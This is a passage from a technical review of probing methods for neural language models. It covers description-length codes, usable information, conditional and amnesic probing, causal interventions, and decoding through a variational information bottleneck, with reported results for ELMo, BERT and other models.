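|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 2.0 = 200 | 100 × 2.0 = 200 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 100 × 1.8 = 180 |
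| 201–400 | first 200 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 | 200 × 1.2 = 240 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 | 400 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Total | | 480 | 820 |

Encoding the 800 labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits. Suppose that a probe trained on all the labels reaches a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits per label with either layer. The layers are equal by that measure, and if the sender and receiver already shared the probe, they could encode the labels in 200 bits. The online code is 280 bits longer than this for layer X and 620 bits longer for layer Y. Voita and Titov interpret the difference as the number of bits needed to describe the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports their interpretation by proving that the difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters.

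The variational code pays for the probe directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ, and Alice communicates a narrower distribution β in place of exact values:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Weights that can vary without making the predictions much worse need little precision, so they take few bits to encode. Voita and Titov's method also removes units from the probe during training if they save fewer bits on the labels than they take to encode. The variational information bottleneck has a similar objective, but it penalizes information in the message instead of in the decoder's weights.

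They tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and control tags, using an MLP with two intermediate layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
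| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task's arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but the code for the arbitrary tags was much longer. For layer 1, the variational method shrank the probe's two intermediate layers to 55 and 35 units on the real task, but only to 272 and 260 on the control. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight, while ranking them by description length gave the right order in all ten.

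This is a fairly easy test, though, because arbitrary word tags have no pattern to discover. Any code must specify the tag at least once for each distinct word, whatever the hidden states are like. A more informative comparison is with an untrained network, for which Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. On a larger tagging dataset, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

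Description length depends on the size of the dataset, so changing the size can change which of two representations ranks higher. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, explained this with a curve that plots a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Standard probing measures the curve's height at one dataset size, mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data, and the online code measures the area under it up to *n* examples.

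In their example, the label is the parity of a hidden selection of input bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). One representation is the label itself with occasional random errors, and the other is the raw input. If 10% of the noisy labels are wrong, encoding each true label takes about 0.47 bits, however much data there is. If the input has 100 bits, the raw input is useless until the learner has seen about 100 independent examples, after which it can work out which bits were selected and predict perfectly. The noisy label therefore gives a shorter total code for datasets of up to roughly 210 examples, and the raw input does for larger ones.

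Whitney and colleagues proposed choosing a target loss in advance and adding up only the loss above it, however many examples that takes. With a target of 0.2 bits, the total for the raw input stops at about 80 bits, while the total for the noisy label grows without limit because its loss never falls to the target. The experimenter has to decide what loss counts as solving the task, but the result no longer depends on the size of the dataset.

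Online codes are still in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies one to Chronos, a time-series model, and also uses control tasks with random labels. As with selectivity, such a control is uninformative if every example gets its own random label.

### Usable information

A more direct way to limit the reader is to specify which predictors count. Xu and colleagues start from a set 𝒱 of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and replace the perfect reader in Shannon's definitions with the best member of the set:

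$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Z \mid H)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H \to Z) = \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z) - \mathrm{Ent}_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid H)$$

"inf" is the lowest average penalty that predictors in 𝒱 can reach or approach, and Ent_𝒱(Z) is the lowest penalty when the predictors have no access to H. 𝒱 must include predictors that ignore H, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

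Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Suppose a hidden state H has two entries, A and B, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Z be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The mutual information I(Z;H) is 1 bit. A linear probe can't use it, because raising A from 0 to 1 raises Z when B is 0 and lowers Z when B is 1. The probe's best forecast is always ½, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer keeps A and B and adds a third entry, |A − B|, a linear probe can read Z from that entry, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

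This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which assumes a reader that can compute any function of the state. Such a reader could process the original state itself and predict Z just as well as from the processed one. A linear probe can't compute |A − B|, so this argument doesn't apply to linear probes.

Probing experiments already give the property's entropy minus the probe's held-out cross-entropy, which is a lower bound on the mutual information. Under this definition, the same number also estimates the information usable by that kind of probe. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimate's error. For typical families of predictors, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The bound is looser for more complex families.

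Usable information depends on the choice of predictor family 𝒱, and no choice is neutral. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) treat this choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. They also point out that usable information does not measure how many examples are needed to find the best predictor, and they recommend description length as a complement.

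Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure the information that a learner with a stated prior can extract after seeing N labelled examples. Processing the input can increase this quantity, and as N grows it approaches the usable information for the learner's family of predictors. It can also be negative. With very few labels, the learner overfit to BERT's large vectors and would have predicted better from tag frequencies alone. This measure revised the 2020 position, which described only the case of unlimited data, where, as Pimentel and Cotterell put it, "there is no point in using pre-trained functions".

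### Conditioning on a baseline

Many studies subtract the score of a simple baseline, such as the word's context-free vector, from the score of the hidden state. This can mislead when the baseline and the hidden state hold different parts of the answer. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A probe on the word vectors gives "record" its more common tag both times, so it gets 75% of the words right. A hypothetical representation encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word, so a probe on it gets only 25% right. The difference is −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

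Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline joined to the hidden state and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;H]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

In the example, the difference is 100% minus 75%, a 25-point advantage for the representation. When the score is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates I_𝒱(H → Z | B), the usable information about Z that H adds for a reader who already has B.

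The gain that Pimentel and colleagues defined is also a conditional information, but they estimated it with separate probes on H and c(H). Using separate probes makes no difference for a perfect reader, since H determines the word, but it does for a limited reader, which may have trouble recovering the word from H. Supplying B directly keeps that difficulty from lowering the hidden state's score.

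Hewitt and colleagues used the method on the question that control tasks had raised about ELMo, namely whether its first layer represents parts of speech better than its second or only makes the word easier to identify. Using linear probes and the word vectors as the baseline, they found these amounts of usable information, in bits:

| Property | Subtracting the baseline: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditioning on it: layer 1 / layer 2 |
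|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |

For part of speech, conditioning cut the gap between the layers from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so about half of the first layer's advantage came from information that the word vector already supplied. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, conditioning showed that part-of-speech information not available from the word itself lasts much deeper into the network, whereas the usual subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

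The result depends on what the baseline B contains. A word's own vector doesn't encode which words surround it, so these figures are compatible with the context-only hypothesis, under which the probe predicts the tag from the identities of the surrounding words. Adding the neighbours' vectors to B could test this hypothesis.

### A probe with the form of an attention head

None of these measures determines which family of probes to use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed that, to find out how much information a component could extract from the hidden states it receives, one should train a probe with exactly the same form as that component. A linear probe on the last layer already follows this principle, because the network's own output step is linear. Despite its name, the principle restricts only the form of the probe, which still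 receives the full hidden states.

They applied it to attention heads, the units within an attention block that determine how much each word draws on the others. A head multiplies the hidden states by two learned matrices, K and Q, and compares the results for each pair of words:

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((K h_i)^{\top} Q h_j\big)$$

The attentional probe has the same form but starts with random matrices, which the experimenters train to predict a sentence's grammatical tree. It scores a tree by multiplying the weights w_{ij} of all its links, then divides that score by the sum of the scores of all possible trees to get a probability. A theorem from graph theory makes it possible to compute this sum without listing the trees.

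The experimenters estimated that the hidden states contain 31.2 bits about the tree of an average English sentence. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa (82%), in each case from a middle or later layer. It could not do this with an untrained transformer, so training makes this information accessible. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the 31.2-bit estimate came from a deep network that may have missed some information. When the experimenters forced K and Q to be equal, as in some earlier syntax probes, the best result in English dropped to 23 bits, so those earlier probes probably underestimated what an attention head could read.

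The finding is about what a head could extract if its weights were suitable. In a final experiment, Pimentel and colleagues built trees from the attention weights produced by BERT's own K and Q matrices. No single head's attention weights closely resembled a syntax tree, although several heads might each use part of the syntactic information.

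## Whether the network uses what can be decoded

A probe can decode information that the network does not use. One way to show this is to train a network on a task for which some property is useless, then test whether a probe can still decode that property.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard dataset they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example and could not help the model choose an answer. They trained a second model on an equally large sample of the full dataset, where tense varied, and probed both models for tense. They repeated the procedure for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the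 object. These are the probe accuracies for one recurrent network, in percent, where guessing gives 50:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

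Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the letter well above chance, though less accurately when the hidden states were smaller. High probe accuracy therefore cannot show that a network uses a property, and finding that out takes a different kind of experiment.

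### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed deleting a property from H and measuring whether the network gets worse at its own task. They applied this to BERT's word predictions:

1. Train a linear probe to confirm that H encodes the property.
2. Remove the directions in H that the probe relies on.
3. Pass the altered state to the rest of the network and measure the change in its predictions.
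4. Compare this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.
5. Supply the correct labels as an extra input, retrain the output step, and check whether performance recovers.

For a single direction, given by a vector *w* of length one, the removal in step 2 is

$$h' = h - (w^{\top} h)\,w$$

The new state *h′* has no component along *w*, so a probe that uses only that direction gives every state the same score. Another probe may still decode the property from other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe's accuracy was at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

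In the first experiment BERT's input included the word it had to output, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. The last three columns show how many of the hidden state's 768 dimensions they removed and BERT's word accuracy afterwards:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
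| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by about 4. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT. Six properties are too few for that test to mean much, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can decode a property well even when BERT's predictions don't depend on it.

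With the target word hidden from BERT, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy far more for some kinds of word than for others. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to output content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and". One would expect this if BERT had been using part of speech to choose the word.

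### What else the removal damages

Removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves little of any kind of information, which makes the first row of the table hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, running from the average state of all the other labels to the average state of that label. LEACE comes with a proof that it removes everything a linear probe could use. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy in percent after removing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing as many random directions:

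| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those cases are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the other two methods, random removal had almost no effect, and removing the property always had a larger effect. These results are still evidence that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing the 45 tags lowered performance by 23 to 29 points instead of about 80.

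Even precise methods remove information that is correlated with the property. For example, a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its grammatical role, so deleting the role also deletes some information about position. The random control is unlikely to reveal this, because random directions seldom line up with a correlated property. Restoring the labels is not a decisive check either, because the retrained model may use them to make up for other damage, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge.

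Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured such side effects directly. In sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", they changed the grammatical number that BERT's hidden state encoded for "boy" and checked whether the number encoded for "keys" changed too. They scored each method on completeness (how fully it changed the target property) and selectivity (how little it changed the other property, which is not Hewitt and Liang's sense of the term). Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced singular with plural were more reliable than methods that tried to erase number. The scores came from probes trained on separate data, so they have the usual limits of probing.

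### When removal has no effect

If removing a property doesn't reduce accuracy, that does not prove that the network never uses it. Deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy, but deleting them from some middle layers did when the target word was hidden. BERT may have finished using them by the last layer. Later layers can also restore information removed from earlier ones. After Elazar and colleagues deleted the 12 part-of-speech tags from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the information may have survived in another form.

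Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. This task is simple enough to know what the network needs to solve it. Probes could estimate the nesting depth from the hidden states, but deleting the depth directions had no effect on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. However, further interventions inside the attention mechanism indicated that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, which the deletion experiment had not shown.

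Even when a probe's direction affects the output, the components with the largest weights in it may not be responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. They split the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

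Deleting 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer flipped 13% of the answers. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Some of the shared features' larger effect came from selecting them partly for their influence on the answer. The gap was also narrower on statements held out from the ranking, where deleting the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and deleting the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to which features drive the output, but they do better than chance.

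### Decodable but not expressed

Sometimes the information is in the last hidden state, and the output still does not reflect it. The model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on the difference between their logits:

$$\text{logit(are)} - \text{logit(is)} = h^{\top}(w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

Here the two *w* vectors are the rows for these words in the network's last matrix, the readout. The choice between the words depends only on the component of *h* along the difference between these rows. If the states for singular and plural subjects differ only in directions perpendicular to that difference, a probe can distinguish them even though they lead to the same choice.

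Early in training, Pythia-6.9B encoded subject number without expressing it in its output. *Learning to Read Out* also paired the hidden states from this stage with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints. Even the best of these readouts did no better than chance, although the probe was close to perfect. To test whether the readout's learning causes such delays, *Learning to Read Out* trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The gap between probe and output, measured here on how common the next token was, closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 with the faster ones. Each setting had only one run, and the models had 31 million parameters.

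Fully trained models can also fail to give an answer that a probe can decode from their hidden states. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer only 35% to 53% of the time.

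Ding and Zhang then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, used a direction that distinguished the two answers. They measured how much its output changed when they swapped cause and effect in a question. Deleting the direction removed 96% of this difference, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, although the test used questions that agreed with common sense, not the ones that produced the gap. LEACE, applied to the answer labels, removed only 22% of the difference, so the direction probably contains more than the answer. Pushing the hidden state along the direction did not reliably change the model's answers. Copying in the complete hidden state from a matched question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this also copied everything else the state contained.

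### Steerable but not decodable

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour where no method of reading the hidden states finds the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the average hidden state for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. The experimenter adds it to the hidden state for a new prompt. The study compared this intervention with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to hidden states at earlier layers. It counted the lens as successful if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at least 10% of cases.

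Across 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but the lens failed at every layer in 10 of 72 cases, and the reverse happened in three. For capitals in the Llama base model, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens at most 5.6%. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases, but no method of reading the hidden states found it in the other five. The six object-colour probes appeared to succeed but failed the control task.

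The lens and the probe read hidden states without the function vector added. They could therefore fail even though steering succeeded, since the vector may specify the task while later layers compute the answer. Scoring may also explain part of the gap. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. In the Llama base model, lens accuracy on capitals was at most 7.8% even after steering. Since the lens at the last layer is the model's own output step, this suggests that the answer often came later in the generated text.

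### The encoding probe

Probe accuracies for two properties are also hard to compare. At the best layers of the speech model wav2vec2, a linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not show which of the two accounts for more of the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* reverses the direction with an encoding probe, which predicts H from a list of known features. The measure is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in H that the prediction misses. To find a feature's contribution, the experimenter removes it from the list, refits the probe and records the increase:

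$$\text{contribution of } Z = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features except } Z) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features})$$

Suppose A and B are independent variables, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden state consists of 99 copies of A and one of B. An ordinary linear probe can read both perfectly, but in the encoding probe A contributes 0.99 and B only 0.01.

A version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers came close to this extreme. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds better than chance from the model's top layers, but removing phonetic features from the encoding probe barely raised the unexplained variance. Removing the speaker's identity raised it from a very low level to nearly 1. In the original model, the speaker was easier to decode than the speech sound, but phonetic features contributed more to the encoding probe than the speaker's identity did.

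Correlated features complicate these comparisons. If the list in the example also contained a duplicate of A, removing either copy alone would leave the unexplained variance at zero, because the other could replace it. Both would appear to contribute nothing, though removing them together would raise the figure to 0.99. *Beyond Decodability* therefore also removes groups of features together. A feature can also receive credit for something missing from the list. In BERT, syntactic features contributed even when the list included a vector for the word itself, but it omitted the neighbouring words, so the context-only hypothesis could still explain the result. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how many values describe it. In wav2vec2, compressing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut their contribution to about 57% of its original size.

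A large contribution does not show that the network uses the information either. In the 100-entry example, the network's output might depend only on the one entry that holds B.

### Evidence of use

A bottleneck decoder can also recover information that the subject model does not use. If the decoder predicts a target from a two-bit code T, those bits came from H, but the encoder may have read them from directions that the subject model's later layers ignore. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change H inside the subject model, run the remaining layers, and compare the effect on the output with that of an equally large random change. When the code is a passage of text, the experimenter can change H by editing the text and converting it back into a hidden state.

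## Decoding through a variational information bottleneck

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) used speech to argue that a compression can be judged only relative to a second variable, which determines what information is relevant. A transcript is far smaller than a recording and is enough if only the words matter, but it is nearly useless for identifying the speaker because it drops the voice. For a hidden state H, the second variable is the target Y. The method looks for a code T that keeps the information in H about Y and as little else as possible.

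### The objective

The encoder is a rule p(t | h) that gives the probability of each code *t* for a hidden state *h*. It should minimise

$$-I(Y;T) + \beta\, I(H;T)$$

The first term rewards information about the target Y, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes all information about the hidden state H. (The variational code for probes used the same letter for a distribution over weights.) At β = 0.1, an extra bit about Y offsets the penalty for up to ten extra bits about H.

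Tishby and colleagues put β on the prediction term instead, so in their formula a large β means little compression. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) still follows this convention. Replacing β with 1/β makes the two versions equivalent, but readers need to know which formula was used to interpret a reported value of β.

If H has only a few possible values and all the probabilities are known, the best encoder satisfies

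$$p(t \mid h) \;\propto\; p(t)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid h)\,\|\,p(y \mid t)\big)\Big)$$

Two hidden states that lead to the same forecast of Y therefore get the same code probabilities, even if they differ in other ways. Tishby and colleagues found such encoders by applying this equation repeatedly. This method is impractical for hidden states with thousands of continuous entries, whose true distribution nobody knows.

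### Two bounds and a trainable loss

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both mutual informations with bounds that a neural network can compute. The information kept is

$$I(H;T) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t \mid h)\,\|\,p(t)\big)\big]$$

Here p(t) is the overall distribution of codes, averaged over every hidden state the subject model might produce, which is too much to compute. Alemi and colleagues substituted a simple distribution r(t). Since log p(t|h)/r(t) is the sum of log p(t|h)/p(t) and log p(t)/r(t), averaging gives

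$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t \mid h)\,\|\,r(t)\big)\big] = I(H;T) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(t)\,\|\,r(t)\big) \;\ge\; I(H;T)$$

The substitute can only overstate the information kept, and it is exact when r matches p(t).

For the information predicted, the bound is the one that applies to probes, with T in place of H. If q(y | t) is the decoder's forecast, then

$$I(Y;T) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid t)\big]$$

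The gap is again the average extra charge for forecasting badly. The entropy of the target is the same whatever the encoder and decoder do, so training can ignore it. What remains is the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h,y}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim p(t \mid h)}\big[-\log q(y \mid t)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t \mid h)\,\|\,r(t)\big)\Big]$$

Lowering this loss lowers an upper bound on the original objective (apart from the constant).

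### Training with a noisy code

In the most common version, the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the code's *d* entries and draws the entry from that Gaussian distribution. If r is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge has an exact formula, in nats:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big)$$

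An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every hidden state has a KL penalty of zero, but it is pure noise and carries no information about the hidden state. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. The encoder can therefore make the entries the decoder needs more precise, at a higher penalty, and leave the rest noisy.

A training step works as follows:

1. Run the frozen subject model and take the hidden state *h*.
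2. Let the encoder compute μ(h) and σ(h).
3. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε and form the code t = μ(h) + σ(h)ε, entry by entry.
4. Let the decoder forecast the target from *t*, and record −log q(y | t).
5. Add β times the KL charge.
6. Adjust the weights of the encoder and decoder to lower the total.

Step 3 is called the reparameterisation trick. Because all the randomness is in ε, *t* changes smoothly with μ and σ, and the program can calculate how each encoder weight affects the loss.

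A code can also be one of *k* tags. The encoder gives each tag a probability, and the KL penalty is a sum over the tags. Picking a single tag is not differentiable, so Li and Eisner trained with a weighted blend of tags (the Gumbel-softmax method) and moved the blend closer to a single tag as training went on.

### Keeping one bit out of two

Recall the hidden state with two independent fair bits, where A records whether the subject is plural and B whether the sentence came from a novel or a newspaper. The target is the verb form, which depends only on A. These are the objective's values for four possible codes, in bits:

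| Code T | I(Y;T) | I(H;T) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | β |
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 + β |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | −1 + 2β |

For any β between 0 and 1, the code that passes only A has the lowest objective of any code, including noisy ones. A is part of H, so a code has at least as much information about H as about A. The objective is therefore at least −(1 − β) I(A;T), which is never below −1 + β, the value for the code that passes only A. At β = 0, keeping B does not raise the objective, so minimizing it need not remove B. Above β = 1, passing even A raises the objective, and the best code is a constant.

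Before compression, separate linear probes recover A and B from H without error. When trained on the ideal code T, a probe for A is still always right, but a probe for B is right only half the time. A more powerful probe for B would do no better because I(B;T) is zero.

One bit of the hidden state is therefore enough to predict the verb form. This doesn't show that the subject model uses that bit, or that B was absent from H, where the earlier probe found it.

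The result also depends on A and B being independent. If they agreed in 80% of sentences, a probe for B on the same code would be right 80% of the time, even though the encoder kept only A.

### Compressed words for a parser

Li and Eisner trained their compressed ELMo codes and parser on nine languages. Each word's code was either a vector of 5 to 512 entries or a single tag from a set of 32, 64 or 128. The parser had to use only these codes to link each word to the word it depends on and label the link with a grammatical relation.

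A second penalty discouraged the codes from including information absent from the word's context-free vector, to keep each code mainly about its own word rather than its neighbours. This penalty mattered little, since without it the codes contained only about 3.5 nats of such information per word, out of about 50.

They then lowered β in steps from 10 to one millionth. The vectors kept more information about both H and the tree, but beyond a certain point the extra information about H barely improved the parses. Vectors with 5 entries did as well as vectors with 256 when both kept the same amount of information, because the larger vectors were noisier. The noise limited how much information the vectors kept more than the number of entries did.

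Compression also removed information that the parser did not need. At moderate compression, 64 learned tags retained on average 71% of the information in human part-of-speech labels, which were not used in training. Common and proper nouns overlapped in the continuous codes, probably because they fill the same positions in a tree. Information about word stems was largely lost. A classifier that had to distinguish stems, such as "play" and "buy" in the codes for "player" and "buyer", was wrong less than 15% of the time after light compression. After moderate compression, it was wrong 66% of the time for ELMo's first layer and 89% for its second.

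For the main comparison, Li and Eisner trained parsers on four kinds of input from ELMo's first layer. The figures are the percentage of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right label:

| Input to the parser | English | French | Chinese | Hindi | Italian | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed state, 1,024 entries | 82.4 | 78.4 | 70.9 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
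| Principal components, 256 entries | 82.3 | 74.9 | 69.7 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| Encoder without noise, 256 entries | 83.9 | 81.6 | 73.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 81.6 |
| Bottleneck code, 256 entries | 85.1 | 82.8 | 75.4 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 82.6 |

The bottleneck code gave better parses than the uncompressed state in eight of the nine languages, all except Hindi. The gain was 2.3 to 4.5 points in seven of them and not statistically significant in Italian. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation regardless of the task, made parsing slightly worse.

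The discrete tags reduced parsing accuracy much more. In English, a parser that received 64 learned tags scored 74.2%, about 11 points below one that received the continuous code. That was still higher than the 71.2% scored by a parser that received human part-of-speech labels, and the learned tags gave better results than the human labels in six languages.

### How compression can help a decoder

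Compression can help an imperfect decoder, such as a parser trained on a few thousand sentences, in two ways. It would not help a perfect decoder, because it cannot add information about the tree.

Like the layers of a network, the encoder can increase the information that a given kind of decoder can use, even as the mutual information falls. The third row of the table isolates this effect by using an encoder of the same form without the noise or the information penalty. On average, the effect accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points gained.

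The noise and the information penalty also limit memorisation. A decoder can lower its training loss by recognising individual training sentences, which does not help with new ones. Telling 10,000 sentences apart takes about 13 bits per sentence, and the penalty discourages the decoder from using those bits unless they also improve its predictions.

Alemi and colleagues saw this in networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained the encoder on images instead of frozen states. With β at 0.001, the error on new images was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. With much smaller values, the network overfitted. Once β passed about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

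Limiting what passes to the decoder does not limit how much of the task the encoder can learn, so the old objection to powerful probes applies to encoders too. For example, if the target is whether A and B differ, a linear probe on H cannot predict it, but an encoder with an intermediate layer can compute the answer and send it as a single bit. The code would then contain something that the subject model had not computed.

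### Charging the probe or charging the message

Voita and Titov's variational code for probes also adds a KL charge to a prediction loss. The two methods differ in what they make noisy and therefore in what they charge for:

| | Variational description length | Variational information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy quantity | The probe's weights | The code T |
| What the KL term charges for | Information in the weights | Information in the message about H |
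| How often the charge applies | Once for the whole dataset | Once for every hidden state |
| Weight of the charge | Fixed, since both terms are bits to transmit | Chosen by the experimenter as β |
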